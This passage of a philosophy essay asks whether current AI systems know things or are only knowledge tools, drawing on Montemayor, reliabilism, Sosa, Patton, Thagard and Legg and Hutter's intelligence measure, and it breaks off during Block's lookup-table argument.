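# Knowledge Tools and Knowledge Producers: Whether Current AI Systems Are Genuinely Intelligent Agents

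## What separates a tool from a knower, and the argument in outline

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are intelligent agents or tools, and about whether they know anything. The question involves both epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and the philosophy of mind. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, was already asking in 1950 whether machines can think.

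A patient has a temperature of 39.2 °C. A thermometer under her tongue shows this reading. A doctor looks at her, feels her forehead, takes her pulse and concludes that she has a high fever. Her son types her symptoms and the reading into a chatbot, and the chatbot's answer is that she has a fever. All three results are correct. Which of the three knows that she has a fever?

Most people would say that the doctor knows and the thermometer does not. The doctor wants to find out what is wrong, has reasons for her conclusion and would revise it if the patient's pulse and skin suggested otherwise. The thermometer has a sensor whose state varies with heat. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because the thermometer is more accurate than a hand on a forehead. The chatbot is harder to classify because its output resembles the doctor's, and the dispute is over whether the process behind that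 output is more like the doctor's or the thermometer's.

A tool is something that a person uses for their own purpose. An agent, in the philosophical sense, is a being that acts for goals of its own. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about, usually trying another way if the first fails. A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides action and inference accordingly. For example, a doctor who believes that a patient has a fever will look for an infection and may prescribe something to lower the fever.

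Knowledge is harder to define. The classical formula, which *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) applies to software, defines it as true belief with a proper justification. A father who assumes a fever every time his child complains will sometimes be right, but even then he doesn't know that the child has a fever. In the paper's terms, he lacks the right connection between his justification and the fact. A chatbot could therefore lack knowledge either because it has no beliefs or because it has the wrong kind of connection to the facts.

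Under these definitions, a knowledge tool is something a person uses to gain knowledge but that knows nothing itself. A knowledge producer is an agent whose own abilities and motives explain why it arrives at a truth.

### How language models and AI agents work

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, calculates probabilities for text. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the words "Her temperature is 39.2 °C, so she has a", a model might assign 0.80 to "fever", 0.12 to "high" and almost nothing to "bicycle" (the figures are invented). The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

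P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training on human writing. Engineers run a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, over a vast amount of text. At each position they compare the model's prediction with the token the human writer used. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.80 and about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats. Training makes "fever" a probable word for a temperature of 39.2 °C because people have written many sentences of that sort, and no engineer has to enter the fact. Most current models are transformers, a design in which the network calculates how much each earlier token should count when it processes the current one. Engineers call this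 calculation "attention", which is also the name of a psychological capacity central to the argument below.

After this training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model produces complete answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an algorithm changes the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. The reward may reflect people's preferences between answers, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

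An AI agent, in the software sense, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory. A controlling program gives the model a task. The model's output may include a request in an agreed format, such as a web search or a command to run. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the output marks the task as finished. Memory consists of notes or files that the program stores and later adds to the input. Such a system could read the patient's thermometer every hour, keep a record, compare it with medical guidelines and alert the doctor when the temperature passed 40 °C.

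Calling such a system an "agent" does not settle whether it is one in the philosophical sense. *Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey, describes the computer-science notion as deliberately minimal: a system that takes inputs and produces outputs to achieve goals. The richer philosophical notion involves intentionality, the way beliefs and desires are about something. In the example, a person gave the instruction to watch the patient's temperature. Defenders of the tool view would say that the goal remained that person's throughout the loop, while their critics would say that at some point the system has the goal too.

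### The argument

The tool view has supporters in several disciplines. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, classify large models as a means for people to pass on what others have worked out, rather than as autonomous agents. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* relays the objection that work between people and machines should not be called "collaboration", because collaborators must be capable of comparable intentional action and responsibility, and current systems are not.

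The fullest philosophical statement comes from Carlos Montemayor (2023), in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*. His own terms for the contrast are "tool AI" and "genuine AI". The book's examples belong to the period of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which in its original form predicted text without the later stage of reinforcement learning and without a loop of tools. He had also contributed to *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, an online collection in which his piece on language and intelligence appeared beside one by David Chalmers on GPT-3 and general intelligence. His case runs over several chapters. Reduced to numbered premises, and with the point about belief made explicit, it goes like this:

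1. Knowledge is success credited to an agent: someone knows when her own abilities explain why she got the matter right.
2. Equal results do not show equal intelligence.
3. The agency that knowledge needs is attention, the selection of relevant information and the suppression of the rest.
4. Attention serves the agent's own needs and goals.
5. Current AI systems have no needs or goals of their own, and no beliefs.

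So current AI systems do not know anything. They are tools that help people to know.

The demand for an agent comes from virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain knowledge as success through ability. For Montemayor, an agent is intelligent only if she meets her needs through her abilities rather than luck. He illustrates the difference by contrasting reliance with trust. We can rely on a refrigerator or a car to do a fixed job, as we do on the thermometer in the fever case. We trust a friend or a teacher on a wide range of subjects, partly because they can tell which problems matter.

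Without the claim about equal results, anyone could cite a chatbot's score on a medical examination as proof that it is intelligent. Montemayor separates "extensionally equivalent" systems, which match or beat human results, from "intensionally equivalent" ones, which also reach those results the way agents do. According to Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, philosophers mostly agree that observable behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent. Noema's *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, an essay on GPT-3, similarly argues that defining understanding as competence at solving problems confuses a cause with one of its effects.

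The opposing tradition is strong in computer science. In *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller cites as classical the definition by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Montemayor replies that tree ferns have thrived in many difficult environments for far longer than humans, and asks whether that makes them intelligent. The example has some force against a loose reading of the definition, but less against a defender who says that ferns achieve very few kinds of goal, or none. That defense depends on what counts as a goal, which the definition doesn't explain.

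Montemayor argues that attention is the relevant kind of agency because it is a mental action, in which an agent selects some information and suppresses the rest. Agents control such actions, he reasons, and this control makes it fair to credit them for a correct conclusion or blame them for a careless one. For example, a doctor who notices a rash and ignores the pattern on the bedsheet has done something that explains her diagnosis.

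He also argues for attention by elimination. Reliability alone is not enough for knowledge. A machine told to fetch coffee at once might do so with perfect reliability and crash into the coffee shop, because nothing in it connects the errand with other things that matter. Knowledge doesn't require conscious experience either, since an experienced driver selects and processes most information about the road without being aware of it and is still responsible for how the car moves. Attention avoids both problems because it connects a reliable skill to the agent's wider plans and can operate without awareness.

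The argument then moves from attention to needs, because information is relevant only to something that somebody needs or wants. Montemayor focuses on cognitive needs, which are conditions an agent must meet, or problems it must solve, to maintain and develop itself as a thinker. A plant keeps itself alive and so has biological needs, but it seems to have no cognitive ones, and he grants it autonomy only in a minimal sense. He emphasizes the choice of problems. Besides solving problems that others set, an intelligent being finds some questions more interesting or pressing than others and changes its priorities as it learns.

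These four claims are about what knowledge and intelligence are, while the fifth is about existing machines and can go out of date. Montemayor supports it in the case of GPT-3 by arguing that people supply the problems, that its text derives from what people wrote to meet their own needs, and that nothing in the system corresponds to a motive. Sometimes he says only that one could argue that all present AI technology is at best extensionally equivalent intelligence.

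Montemayor's book is less direct about belief. He writes mostly of representations, and he doubts that systems like GPT-3 have any with stable contents. He allows that they might, but says this would not change the verdict, since the system would still have no needs for its representations to serve. His argument therefore depends on the missing needs. Someone who starts from the classical definition of knowledge would instead put the missing beliefs first, because that definition requires belief regardless of what one thinks about needs.

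Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the premise. Montemayor borrows an example from the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who asked Google when the first bridge was built and got an answer about the first iron bridge, built in 1779. He concedes that a search engine is not AI, but sees the same lack of comprehension in GPT-3. But if correct answers do not prove intelligence, as he holds, then a wrong answer is weak evidence of its absence, and a later system's correct answer about the bridge would not affect his argument.

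He also cites Turing's remark that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. That limit is relevant to reinforcement learning, but it does not describe the training of a language model on text, which supplies a correction at every token.

### Who denies what

Each premise has its own opponents:

- Reliabilists deny that knowledge needs an agent: what matters for them is whether a belief comes from a process that usually yields truths.
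- *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the gap between results and intelligence, since it defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments.
- Philosophers who ground justification in conscious experience, among them Declan Smithies, deny that attention is enough.
- The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants highly capable machines that pursue human objectives, a plan that assumes intelligence without needs or goals of the machine's own.
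- Interpretationists deny that current systems lack goals and beliefs, because they ascribe such states to anything whose behaviour the ascription reliably explains and predicts.

The last of these disputes is far from settled. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe continuing disagreement over how far we can meaningfully ascribe linguistic or cognitive competence to the models. They connect this disagreement to much older debates about whether artificial neural networks are models of the mind at all.

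### What would count as a thinking machine

Montemayor allows that machines could be intelligent. He agrees with Turing that many kinds of intelligence, especially those concerned with knowledge and problem-solving, do not depend on particular hardware. An epistemic agent directs its own use of the abilities that lead to knowledge. On his account, a machine would genuinely be one, even without being conscious, if it paid attention in the psychological sense in order to satisfy its own cognitive needs. He makes an exception for moral agency, which he thinks requires feeling and which machines could at best simulate.

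Montemayor accepts that if intelligence involves autonomy, then a machine wholly under human control is automation, however useful, and a genuinely intelligent machine is to some extent out of human control. He therefore rejects Russell's hope for machines that are both intelligent and subservient. He thinks the two conflict in principle, so better engineering would not solve the problem. Shared needs might reduce the danger, he thinks, because agents with similar needs tend to attend to similar things and can come to value them together. He does not guarantee this, and he leaves open how likely it is that anyone will build a genuinely intelligent machine.

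## Why knowledge is said to require an agent

The first premise of the tool view is that knowledge is a success credited to an agent. This premise comes from a dispute between reliabilists and virtue epistemologists that began long before language models.

### Reliabilism

Both groups want to separate knowledge from luck. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that the classical definition of knowledge, justified true belief, fails to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives a case like his. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

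Such cases sent philosophers looking for a better link between belief and truth, and reliabilists looked for it in the way a belief comes about. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea by 1931, and Alvin Goldman turned it into a full theory of justification in 1979. His basic principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets it out, is that a belief is justified if a reliable cognitive process produced it. Reliability here is a ratio:

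reliability = true beliefs the process produces ÷ all beliefs the process produces

The ratio need not reach 1, but it must be well above 0.5; Goldman doesn't give an exact threshold. Eyesight, memory and careful reasoning are reliable enough, while guesswork and wishful thinking are not. For a belief reached by inference to be justified, the reasoning must usually give true conclusions when its premises are true, and the premises must themselves be justified, so a doctor who reasons flawlessly from a rumour about her patient doesn't have a justified diagnosis.

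A believer need not be able to say why the process is reliable, or even know that it is. The standard example is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones very accurately but has no idea how she does it. Many philosophers would say she knows which are which. By the same standard, small children and perhaps animals know many things they cannot defend.

The reliabilist principle applies only to beliefs, so it does not cover thermometers, although David Armstrong, an early reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A reliabilist can therefore deny that the thermometer in the fever case knows anything because it has no beliefs, without mentioning agency. But if a machine did have beliefs and formed them reliably, the theory would not exclude it for having no goals of its own.

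### Mr Truetemp

In 1990 Keith Lehrer described Mr Truetemp, a man whose surgeon implants a device in his head. The device measures the surrounding temperature and passes the result to his brain, but nobody tells him about it. From then on he finds himself believing that it is 22 °C or 31 °C, and he is right. He has never checked these beliefs and doesn't know where they come from.

His beliefs are true, and they are justified under Goldman's basic principle because a reliable process produces them. Yet he seems to believe blindly. If he bet his savings on the temperature, we would think him reckless, and it is hard to call his belief knowledge.

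Some reliabilists accept that Truetemp knows the temperature, and they can point out that he is in no worse a position than the chicken-sexer. Others adjust the theory. Goldman later distinguished strong justification, which requires a process that is actually reliable, from weak justification, which requires a process that the believer's community considers reliable. Truetemp has only strong justification. Jack Lyons, writing about a similar case of clairvoyance, proposed that a basic belief must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. A recent implant did not develop that way.

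A virtue epistemologist can say something simpler: Truetemp gets the temperature right because of the device, and none of the credit is his.

### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa, a leading virtue epistemologist, treats a belief as an attempt at the truth, like an archer's shot at a target. His archer, Diana, can succeed in three respects:

- The shot is accurate if it hits the target.
- It is adroit if it shows her skill.
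- It is apt if it hits the target because of her skill.

For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Suppose that Diana aims well, but a gust blows the arrow off course and another gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the wind explains the hit. Smith's belief about Brown has the same defect. He reasoned competently and reached a true belief, but his competence doesn't explain why it was true.

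The account also helps with the old puzzle of why knowledge is worth more than true belief. Linda Zagzebski argued against reliabilists that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Virtue epistemologists reply that an achievement is better than a lucky success, and Duncan Pritchard calls it a compelling idea that success has special value when it is due to ability. This fits how people use tools, since someone who buys an espresso machine wants the coffee and does not admire the machine for an achievement.

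The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a critic can ask whether an ability, or competence, is a person's general tendency to be right about a subject or her tendency to be right when she uses a particular method. The general tendency explains too little, because a person who is usually very bad at judging temperatures may use an excellent method today. A competence tied to a method seems to be just a reliable process, and Sosa's own examples include good eyesight and colour vision. If the critic is right, the agent adds nothing, and a reliable process inside a machine would be just as good.

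Sosa calls a competence "a disposition to succeed when you try", which does distinguish it from a bare process like a thermometer's, since a thermometer doesn't try. This answers the critic only if ordinary seeing and remembering involve trying, which is far from obvious.

Credit may also not be sufficient for knowledge. Henry drives through countryside full of fake barns, which are painted fronts that look real from the road, and by chance points out the only real one. His eyesight seems to explain why he is right, but he could easily have been wrong. Pritchard therefore adds a safety requirement, which is that the believer could not easily have been wrong. This requirement is compatible with the tool view's premise, which is only that credit is necessary for knowledge.

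Sosa also distinguishes two levels of knowledge. Apt belief is "animal" knowledge, while "reflective" knowledge also requires the person to have a competent view of how reliable she is. In Marshall's interview *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa compares the animal level to a long shot that Diana takes in the dark while drunk. She may hit the target through superb skill, but she chose the shot badly because she had no good reason to expect success. A doctor with reflective knowledge can tell which of her diagnoses to trust and which to check with a test.

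Kornblith (2009) argued in *Sosa in Perspective* that the distinction cannot serve the purpose Sosa gives it. *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, a book that defends the distinction, concedes that few philosophers have accepted it.

### Attention in place of reflection

Fairweather and Montemayor, in *Knowledge, Dexterity, and Attention* (2017), agree with Sosa that only agents know things, but they explain agency differently. In Sosa's later work, a person fully exercises epistemic agency when she makes a judgment that aims to answer a question correctly and to do so through competence. This involves a second-order attitude, one towards her own judging. Fairweather and Montemayor think this is too demanding, since most human knowledge comes from skills that people use without thinking about themselves.

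They start from attention, whereas most epistemologists start from belief, and they treat attending as something an agent does, as Montemayor also does in his later book. They emphasize what attention leaves out. An agent's needs and interests make most of the available information irrelevant to what she is doing, which keeps it from overwhelming her. They call the resulting ability to ignore things "virtuous insensitivity".

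They model this kind of thinking on physical dexterity, a concept they take from the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. A juggler has to track several balls, predict where each will fall and move both hands in time, and she will probably drop a ball if she stops to think about her left wrist. They divide the abilities involved into modular processes that run automatically, reflective abilities that assess, and agential abilities that integrate the rest, and they locate epistemic agency in this integration. They argue that automatic performance in a skilled person is often a sign of mastery, and therefore a reason to give her more credit.

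This may explain the Truetemp case better than the demand for reflection does. At first his temperature beliefs are unconnected to anything else in his life. Suppose that after a year he has learned to take a coat when he has a "feeling" that it is cold, and to distrust such feelings beside an oven. It is then natural to say he knows the temperature, even if he has never heard of the implant or asked himself whether he is reliable.

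They also need an account of the success that earns credit, and for that they turn to another idea of Ramsey's. Philosophers usually know it as success semantics, a theory of what gives a belief its content. A doctor wants to bring her patient's temperature down and, believing that he has a fever, gives him paracetamol. Her action can achieve its purpose only if he does have a fever, and that condition is the content of her belief. Put generally:

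A belief has the content that p if, when p is true, acting on the belief would satisfy the believer's desires, whatever they are.

Fairweather and Montemayor adapt this into a standard for good beliefs. Roughly, a belief is good if acting on it and some desire would satisfy that desire through the agent's own integrated abilities. They include abilities in the standard because acting on a false belief can also satisfy a desire. A hiker who wrongly thinks a bear is following her may hurry home and so escape a storm, but her skill at detecting bears did not help her escape.

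If they are right, a system without desires could not have successes of this kind, which is a stronger objection to machine knowledge than one about credit. On Ramsey's original theory, the system's states would have no content either. Montemayor's later doubts about whether GPT-3 has stable representations are consistent with this view. A defender of machine knowledge would have to show that an instruction, or a reward during training, can play the same role as a desire in a person.

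### Does every knower do something?

Ordinary perception is the most obvious problem for the agency premise. When you open your eyes and see that it is raining, you haven't tried to find out, and you could hardly have avoided it. Fairweather and Montemayor answer that even basic perception depends on attention, and that the motives involved are more like needs than intentions, so nobody has to decide to look at the rain.

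The answer works well for a person scanning a crowd for her daughter, but less well when a loud bang in the next street captures your attention and you know at once that something has banged. If attention captured in this way counts as agency, agency is a very modest requirement, and it is less clear why a machine with the right selective process should fail to meet it. If it doesn't count, either you don't know about the bang or some knowledge doesn't require an agent. Fairweather and Montemayor could say that your hearing serves your needs in general, even when you aren't using it for any of them. That would keep the premise, but the argument would then depend on needs and hardly at all on the act of attending.

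Knowledge gained from other people raises a different problem. When a doctor tells her patient that he has a fever, he comes to know it, although she did nearly all the work. Perhaps he deserves a little credit for listening to a doctor rather than to another patient. So the premise has to allow knowledge that depends mainly on somebody else's ability. A defender of the chatbot can then ask why a system that draws on the work of millions of writers should have to do everything itself. The tool theorist can reply that the patient understands the diagnosis and uses it for his own purposes.

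### Speakers and instruments

People also learn from thermometers, but in a different way. Patton (2019), who works on the theory of scientific change, explains the difference by defining epistemic agents and epistemic tools. An epistemic agent can take a stance on a theory, such as accepting or rejecting it. To do this, it must understand the theory and its alternatives, and use reason to choose among them with the aim of gaining knowledge. An epistemic tool is a physical object or system that an agent can use, by some procedure, as an acceptable source of knowledge for answering a question.

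A person delegates authority to someone when she accepts him as an expert on a topic and will accept what he says about it. She relies on a tool without delegating authority to it, and the procedure for using the tool comes from theories that people hold about it. Even a stone can be an epistemic tool if someone drops it into a dark pit and times the fall to estimate the depth.

The difference becomes visible when something goes wrong. If a thermometer shows 35 °C during a snowstorm, its user will find this odd and conclude that it is broken, which the thermometer cannot do. Patton gives the example of the Parkes radio telescope in Australia, which on 25 occasions from 1998 onwards picked up bursts that partly resembled signals from outside the galaxy. They all came during office hours, usually around lunchtime. A new monitor showed that each burst came with another emission at a frequency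 typical of microwave ovens, and the astronomers worked out that colleagues were opening the oven door before it had finished. The telescope had recorded the signals accurately, but only the astronomers could discover what they were.

Patton applies the same reasoning to software. SETI@home, a project that used millions of home computers to search for messages from other civilizations, filtered its signals by five criteria. Its researchers still planned for astronomers to examine any promising candidate, since a program that applies criteria by rote may fail when something unexpected happens. He concludes that no existing tool was an epistemic agent, "barring further progress in artificial intelligence".

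That qualification matters now because Patton's evidence was the rigidity of 2019 software, and a current chatbot can discuss why a thermometer might show 35 °C in the snow. His requirement of understanding still stands, but rigid behaviour no longer settles whether a system meets it. His definition is also much stricter than the one Fairweather and Montemayor need. It excludes infants who have not learned to speak and, if theories have to be sentences, most or all animals.

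In *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, Alvarado classifies AI by its purpose. A coffee maker may keep a researcher awake, but it isn't designed to produce knowledge. AI is epistemic in three respects: developers build it for inquiry, it handles data, and it does so through operations such as prediction and analysis. Alvarado doesn't infer from this that AI has beliefs, and he mentions in a note that some such artifacts may be epistemic agents in their own right. His classification is therefore compatible with the view that AI is a tool, but doesn't prove it.

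In form, a chatbot's answer is more like the doctor's testimony than the thermometer's reading. The son in the fever case gets a sentence about his mother and can object to it, which he cannot do with a thermometer or a medical textbook. If he accepts the answer because the chatbot seems to be an expert, he treats it the way Patton says people treat experts. On Patton's account this is a mistake, because expertise requires understanding.

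But a chatbot is also hard to treat as an instrument. It answers questions on almost everything, and its accuracy varies from one question to the next, whereas a thermometer measures only temperature and its maker can state its margin of error. The son has no procedure in Patton's sense. A hospital would have one if it had tested a model on thousands of fever cases and checked doubtful answers.

A third possibility is that the chatbot relays the testimony of the people who wrote its training data. This is partly true, but a model may produce a sentence that nobody ever asserted, whereas a textbook has authors who can answer for what they wrote. Even excellent sources wouldn't be enough to justify trusting the chatbot. Alvarado repeats a point he made earlier with John Symons, that a good reason to trust a person or method is not automatically a reason to trust a new technology derived from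 it.

The safest policy is to treat a chatbot's answer as an instrument reading, even though it is written in sentences. The user's justification for believing it then comes from the system's record on similar questions or from checking the answer, and he doesn't first need to decide whether the chatbot knows anything.

### Can a language model be a knower?

Several recent writers have argued that language models don't have knowledge, mostly because the models lack reflection. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) grants that models can transmit information reliably, but holds that people established the grounds for that information in advance. Hila argues that reflective knowledge requires people to understand why a claim counts as true or, where they can't, to consistently assess how reliable their sources are. In their own field, they have a duty to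 do both. Hila worries mainly about users, who may stop trying to understand things once a model gives them correct answers.

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that model outputs are not knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, resistance to revision and normative commitment. The idea of normative commitment draws on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that a person who claims to know something places the claim among reasons and must be ready to justify it. The paper recommends "knowledge-building partners", systems that support inquiry while people keep the authority.

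These arguments support the tool view's conclusion from a premise that its main defender rejects. If knowledge requires reflection, the chicken-sexer's knowledge is in doubt along with the chatbot's, and Fairweather and Montemayor wrote their book partly to avoid that result. Reflection is also a risky criterion for excluding machines, because developers can train a model to check its work and to keep a well-supported answer when a user objects. Whether that would count as reflection is disputable, but it would reduce the visible difference between machines and people.

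In *AI Boom or Doom?*, Thagard (2026), a philosopher who has built computer models of thinking for decades, takes the opposite side. He answers six reasons for denying that systems such as ChatGPT know anything: they lack representations, make many mistakes, learn from bad sources, spread misinformation, cannot correct themselves and are not conscious. He concludes that ChatGPT is "at least somewhat capable of knowledge".

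As part of his case, Thagard replaces the classical definition of knowledge with a broader concept, described by standard examples, typical features and the things that the concept explains. On this view, knowledge can consist of images and skills as well as beliefs in the form of sentences, and a system can have more or less of it. He argues that a trained network represents the world through its connections, much as a brain does, and that calling ChatGPT knowledgeable helps to explain why it answers questions so well. He admits that it is weak in practical skill, since it can describe how to milk a cow but cannot milk one.

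He applies Goldman's standard of reliability to mistakes. He cites estimates of ChatGPT's error rate from about 3% to 20%, and considers 3% low enough for knowledge and 20% too high. He also quotes a 2025 ranking in which models' error rates in summarizing documents ranged from 0.7% to 29%.

A single accuracy rate can mislead, however, because reliabilists have never agreed on how broadly to define a process. Eyesight, for example, is reliable in daylight but not in the dark. In an invented example, a model answers 900 questions about common facts with 9 errors and 100 questions about obscure ones with 40 errors. It is right 99% of the time on the common facts, 60% on the obscure ones and 95.1% overall. Whether it "knows" an obscure fact depends on which of these figures we use. Thagard notes that errors are more common in specialized research and recent events, so a reliabilist would do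 better to judge the model one subject at a time.

His reply about bad sources has a similar limit. He says a stray document that names Toronto as the capital of Canada does little harm because many others name Ottawa. That protects the model against rare errors but not common ones. It also fails to meet Goldman's requirement for inference wherever the training data contain claims that nobody had good reason to believe.

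The agency premise bears most directly on self-correction. Thagard presents the sceptic as arguing that people correct their mistakes because they want to be accurate, while ChatGPT has no such goal. He replies that users report errors, developers retrain the model, experts review its output and step-by-step reasoning allows it to check for consistency. People do most of this work, and we don't credit thermometers with correcting themselves when a factory improves them after customers complain. The consistency checks are better evidence for his side because they happen within the system, although a defender of the tool view will ask whose aim they serve.

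Elsewhere Thagard counts the lack of motives as an advantage. People often believe what suits them, and he thinks computers are immune to this because they have no emotional stake in the answer. He may be right, but a motive can also make someone more careful. The doctor looks again when the pulse does not fit the temperature because she wants to help her patient. A reliabilist requires only that she look again, for whatever reason, whereas Fairweather and Montemayor give her credit for the diagnosis because the person who wanted to help is the one who looked again.

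## Same results from a different process

Reliabilists judge a belief by how often the process behind it yields truths, whatever that process is. Many computer scientists similarly judge intelligence by what a system achieves. Montemayor's second premise is that achievement is not enough, because a machine could match people's results without being intelligent.

### Defining intelligence by results

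Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with this test. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes of questioning.

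Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, accept that leading chatbots routinely pass the Turing test, sometimes more reliably than people do, but deny that the models judge anything. Rapaport (2025) notes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that some people infer from a pass that the models show signs of thinking, while others deny this because of the Chinese Room argument. In that argument, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who follows written rules for handling Chinese characters and so produces good answers in Chinese without understanding the language.

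Under Russell's definition, which covers more than conversation, people and machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Montemayor likes that the definition links motives to successful action, as Ramsey's success semantics does, and that researchers can test it because it refers to actions rather than to awareness. But it doesn't specify which objectives are worth having, so it leaves out the choice of problems that Montemayor emphasizes.

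Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent's policy, the rule that fixes what it does next given everything it has observed and done so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1.
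- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so a simple environment has a low K.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ is the agent's score.

Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, a light is always green and the agent earns rewards by predicting green. The shortest program for this environment is 2 bits long, so its weight is 1/4. In the second, the colours follow a more complicated pattern that takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A nearly always predicts green and can expect a reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. Agent B keeps looking for patterns, even where there are none, and can expect 0.5 in the first and 1.0 in the second.

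Υ(A) = 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.231

Υ(B) = 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 1.0 ≈ 0.156

A wins because of the weights, even though B masters the harder environment and has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against 0.55. In the full measure, there are far more complex environments than simple ones, which partly makes up for their small weights.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects this use of the razor. The measure is also difficult to use in practice. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe it as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true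 score but is not guaranteed to reach it.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects to measuring general intelligence with a single score. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible model with different weights will give it a very different score. This objection removes the assumption that we can rank people, octopuses and chatbots on one scale, but not the link between intelligence and achieving goals.

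### Is a tree fern intelligent?

Montemayor uses the example of tree ferns, which have thrived in difficult environments for longer than humans, to challenge Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence. He calls their formula a valuable contribution and allows that something like it may be necessary for defining universal intelligence, but he denies that it is sufficient for genuine intelligence.

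The formula applies even to a fern, because it responds to light and water by growing, and any rule that connects inputs to outputs counts as a policy. But its score would be very low, because a fern can do few things and most computable environments reward something other than growing towards the light. The long record of survival also belongs to the lineage, which natural selection adapted over millions of years, rather than to a single fern, which would die if planted in a desert.

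A defender of the measure can therefore accept that ferns have a tiny amount of intelligence. Some scientists would not find this absurd. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes rapid growth in research on cognition in organisms without neurons, including bacteria, slime moulds and plants. Montemayor admits that it is controversial whether plants lack cognitive needs.

Montemayor has a stronger point about where success comes from. In the formula, the environment supplies rewards whether or not the agent cares about them. The equation therefore fits both an animal looking for food and a program collecting points its designer has defined. Legg and Hutter see this as an advantage because it allows comparisons between very different systems, but Montemayor thinks the formula leaves out what makes a success the agent's own.

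### Extensional and intensional equivalence

Montemayor borrows his two terms from logic. Two descriptions have the same extension if they apply to exactly the same things, even when their meanings, or intensions, differ. The textbook example is "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys". Programmers similarly distinguish a program's results from how it calculates them. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program can add them one at a time and another can multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both get 5,050, and their results would also match for any other stopping point.

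An extensionally equivalent system matches or beats people, either on particular tasks or in general. It optimizes how it processes information without an agent's guidance, so someone outside the system must interpret its output. An intensionally equivalent system may succeed exactly as often, but it performs its tasks because it is motivated to pay attention to whatever is relevant to its own cognitive needs.

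Montemayor's intensional equivalence requires processing that serves the motives, goals and needs of an agent. It does not mean using the same method as a person, though the example of the two adding programs might suggest that. He argues that even a machine that simulated the causal processes of human neurons would fall short if its processing did not serve an agent in this way. He also allows different hardware, so a creature with needs and attention could presumably do sums in a way no human ever has. Evidence about a system's method therefore helps to classify it only if it reveals something about needs or attention.

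He also grants that if intelligence just means solving problems, simulated intelligence is still intelligence. So the dispute is partly about what the word "intelligence" means. The rest is about whether the success belongs to the agent in the way he thinks knowledge requires.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument for examining how a system produces its results. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. Each time the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line, until the hour is up.

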